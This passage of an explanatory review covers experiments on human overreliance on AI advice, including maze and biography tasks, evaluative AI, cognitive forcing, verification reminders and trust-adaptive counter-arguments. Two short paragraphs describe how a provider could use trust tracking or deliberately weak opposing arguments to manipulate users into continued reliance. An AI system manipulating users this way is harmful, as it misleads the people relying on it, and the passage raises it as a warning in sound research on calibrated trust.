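Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants saw a maze and had to pick the true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

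The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in small ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in large ones (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Following the path takes only a little less effort than solving a small maze, but far less than solving a large one.

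The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves, and they accepted as many wrong suggestions as people who got no explanation. In the third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, though, up to about 18% of users might still accept one.

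In one of the other two experiments, people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last, people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The offer changed until they had no clear preference. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

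Together, the experiments are good evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when checking is easy or errors are expensive. But the explanation for every wrong suggestion contained a visible mistake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that real systems don't provide such ideal explanations.

### When effort is not enough

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied a difficulty that extra effort may not overcome. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as physician or psychologist. A program's prediction appeared above the text, and for about half the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the program got wrong.

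The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone picks the same profession and 1 when all five professions are equally popular. The biographies' scores ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighting accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies they accepted slightly more. The trend was significant for acceptance (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy, and separate comparisons for easy, medium and hard biographies found no significant differences. Even on easy biographies, when the program's prediction was wrong, people were less accurate than without any AI, whether or not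 they saw highlighting.

Explanations thus helped with hard mazes and with easy biographies. These results are compatible because the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. A biography is hard to classify when it fits more than one profession, and highlighting a word such as "patients" doesn't help the reader choose between physician and psychologist.

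An explanation is *checkable* if, when the answer is wrong, the reader can find a fault in the explanation with less effort than it takes to work out the answer alone. Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Finding those factors by hand would take a while, but multiplying them takes a minute, and a wrong pair would give a different product.

Suppose a program predicts that a loan applicant will default, and gives low savings and a short credit history as its main reasons. This may be a faithful account of how the program made its prediction. A loan officer can confirm both facts, but they would be equally true if the applicant went on to repay the loan, so confirming them doesn't show whether the prediction is right. To judge how likely a default is, the officer would need to know how often people with such records default.

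### Evidence for and against

Many answers have no short proof, but a system can at least present the case against them. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always states an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI tools work like Bluster and proposes an alternative, *evaluative AI*, that works like Prudence.

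Miller sketches a program that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program might list the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The program doesn't recommend a diagnosis for the doctor to accept or reject.

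The proposal draws on research into how experts make decisions. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a system of this kind. It uses a measure called *weight of evidence*, which for a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e is usually

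weight = log [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

Positive weights indicate evidence for the hypothesis, and negative weights indicate evidence against it. People made more accurate decisions with this system than with an AI recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the AI, but under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. These results are more encouraging than those for two-sided rationales in Palod and colleagues' experiment, where the benefits could have been due to chance.

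### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* changes what the reader has to do and leaves the explanation as it is. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. They tried making people decide before seeing the advice, making them wait for it, and letting them choose whether to see it.

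These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but Miller notes that they didn't significantly improve overall performance. He also objects that they only make Bluster pause before stating an opinion, because the explanation still supports a single answer. The designs gave the most help to people with a high *need for cognition*, those motivated to think hard.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition.

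Another way to make readers think is to withhold part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check a path or a spelling themselves, so a fuller explanation probably gave them more to check.

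The full and partial explanations again helped people more if they had a high need for cognition. But Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of single predictions improved reliance among people with a low need for cognition, so personality doesn't consistently predict who will benefit.

The most direct recent test of deciding before seeing an AI's advice found that this did harm. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI advising them was wrong about four students. Half the participants saw its advice immediately, and the others had to make their own prediction first.

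Those who decided first accepted significantly more of the wrong advice. Their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% acceptance rate to about 61%. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either group. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to another opinion. After the Eurovision experiment, they had suggested the opposite, that people who decide first become attached to their own answers.

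All participants saw the same four errors, so the result may depend on those cases. They also had nothing to lose from a wrong prediction. In an earlier experiment that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. The effect of deciding first may therefore vary between tasks, and designers can't assume it will protect users.

### Less reliance on good advice too

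A warning or an obstacle can reduce overreliance by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three interventions with 400 people, who answered hard law school entrance questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. On the law school questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. One group saw ordinary advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

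The table gives the results for law school questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The persuasive and informative effects are changes from ordinary advice, calculated as in the earlier tables.

| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Persuasive effect (points) | Informative effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | | |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | −3.5 | 17 |
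| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | −16 | 4 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | −13.5 | 11 |

Highlighting uncertain words had almost the same effect whether the advice was right or wrong, so it mostly made people warier. Leaving out the final answer reduced overreliance most. People also followed less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04).

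The reminder did not significantly improve that ratio on the bean-counting task, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction in Skitka's flight simulator had no effect. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes, so the reminder's success may not last.

On the bean-counting task, leaving out the final answer reduced reliance on good advice almost as much as reliance on bad advice. The share of people who moved their estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. If the experiment had measured only overreliance, this would have looked like a clear success.

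The interventions also did little to correct people's confidence. On the law school questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. The reminder was again a partial exception, because among people who followed the advice, it made confidence rise less when the advice was wrong.

### Matching the argument to the reader's trust

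If a counter-argument makes everyone warier, a system could reserve it for people who trust the system too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on science questions and, with doctors, on medical diagnoses. Participants worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

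The researchers therefore showed reasons why the AI might be wrong only when trust was above 8, and reasons why it might be right only when trust was below 5. In a test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, people with high trust accepted 42.4% of wrong answers, down from 56.4%. People with low trust rejected 44.4% of right answers, down from 65.1%.

Counter-arguments generally helped less when people saw them with every answer. When a simulated AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting people who always saw counter-arguments did worse than those who never saw any. In another test, a ten-second pause before the final decision helped people whose trust was high. A false ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help people whose trust was low.

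These results need to be tested in larger experiments. The groups had only 20 to 30 people, and the main comparisons covered only moments of high or low trust. The interventions could have changed who reached those levels and when, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. The method would also be hard to use outside an experiment, because people won't rate their trust after every answer. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction, their estimates had a correlation of at most about 0.51 with people's actual ratings on new data.

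A provider could also misuse this method by giving users who doubt the system reasons to trust it, but never giving users who trust it reasons to doubt it. Each user would then see only the reasons most likely to keep them using the product. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

### Who writes the opposing case

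An explanation that gives evidence for and against a hypothesis is still selective, as Miller accepts, because someone has to choose the points on each side. But including both sides changes which facts are likely to be missing. In the car wash example, a case for driving would almost certainly have mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. Models can often state such an obstacle when asked about it directly, so asking for the other side may bring it out.

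However, a model can't supply a fact it doesn't have, and a model that writes both sides may overlook the same things in both. A provider that wants readers to accept its answers also has a reason to make the opposing case weak. Readers who expect an opponent's best argument might then become more confident in the answer, as some of Barnett and colleagues' participants did after seeing a weak stick. In court, each side chooses its own lawyer. The nearest equivalent would be for a separate model to write the opposing case, and for its developer to reward it for helping readers reach correct decisions.

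Even an honest opposing case can mislead if it makes a strong answer look doubtful. Suppose two diagnoses start out equally likely, and six independent findings bear on them. Three favour the first diagnosis and multiply its odds by 8, 5 and 3. The other three count against it, but only multiply the odds by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The combined odds are

8 × 5 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 60 to 1

so the first diagnosis is about 98% likely to be right. A doctor who sees three points on each side and treats them as balanced will be about 48 percentage points too doubtful. Displaying the weights would reduce this risk, provided that they are accurate. Written arguments have no such common scale, and a fluent model can make a minor objection sound serious.

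An opposing argument would be more informative if it appeared only when there was a real reason to doubt the recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason did this with a language model that answered each question ten times and recommended its most common answer. When trust was high, people saw an argument for the other answer only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached it. If the model is less consistent when it is wrong, the appearance of an opposing argument is itself a sign that the recommendation may be wrong.

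### Time and annoyance

People like the idea of careful advice more than they like using it. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Yet in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues also found the advice less helpful with each intervention than without one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing evidence for and against takes more mental effort, and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

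Safeguards vary widely in how much time they add, and extra time doesn't guarantee better checking. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a reminder to verify added little time, but leaving out the final answer nearly doubled the time people spent on bean-counting advice, relative to their first estimate. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who decided first took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the others, but accepted more wrong advice.

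Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a ten-second pause lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and has no effect on acceptance of right ones. Over 100 answers, the pauses take about 17 minutes. If the system is right 80% of the time, users accept three fewer wrong answers, which is about six minutes of waiting for each one avoided. If it is right 98% of the time, they accept 0.3 fewer on average, which is almost an hour of waiting for each one avoided.

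It may be reasonable to spend an hour checking to prevent a wrong diagnosis, but few people would do so to avoid a bad film recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI mainly for decisions that are important, infrequent and leave enough time to explore the options. Spillner and colleagues suggest that systems could ask people to decide first only when the AI's confidence is low. Users would then spend less time on answers that are probably right, but errors the AI made with high confidence would go unchecked.
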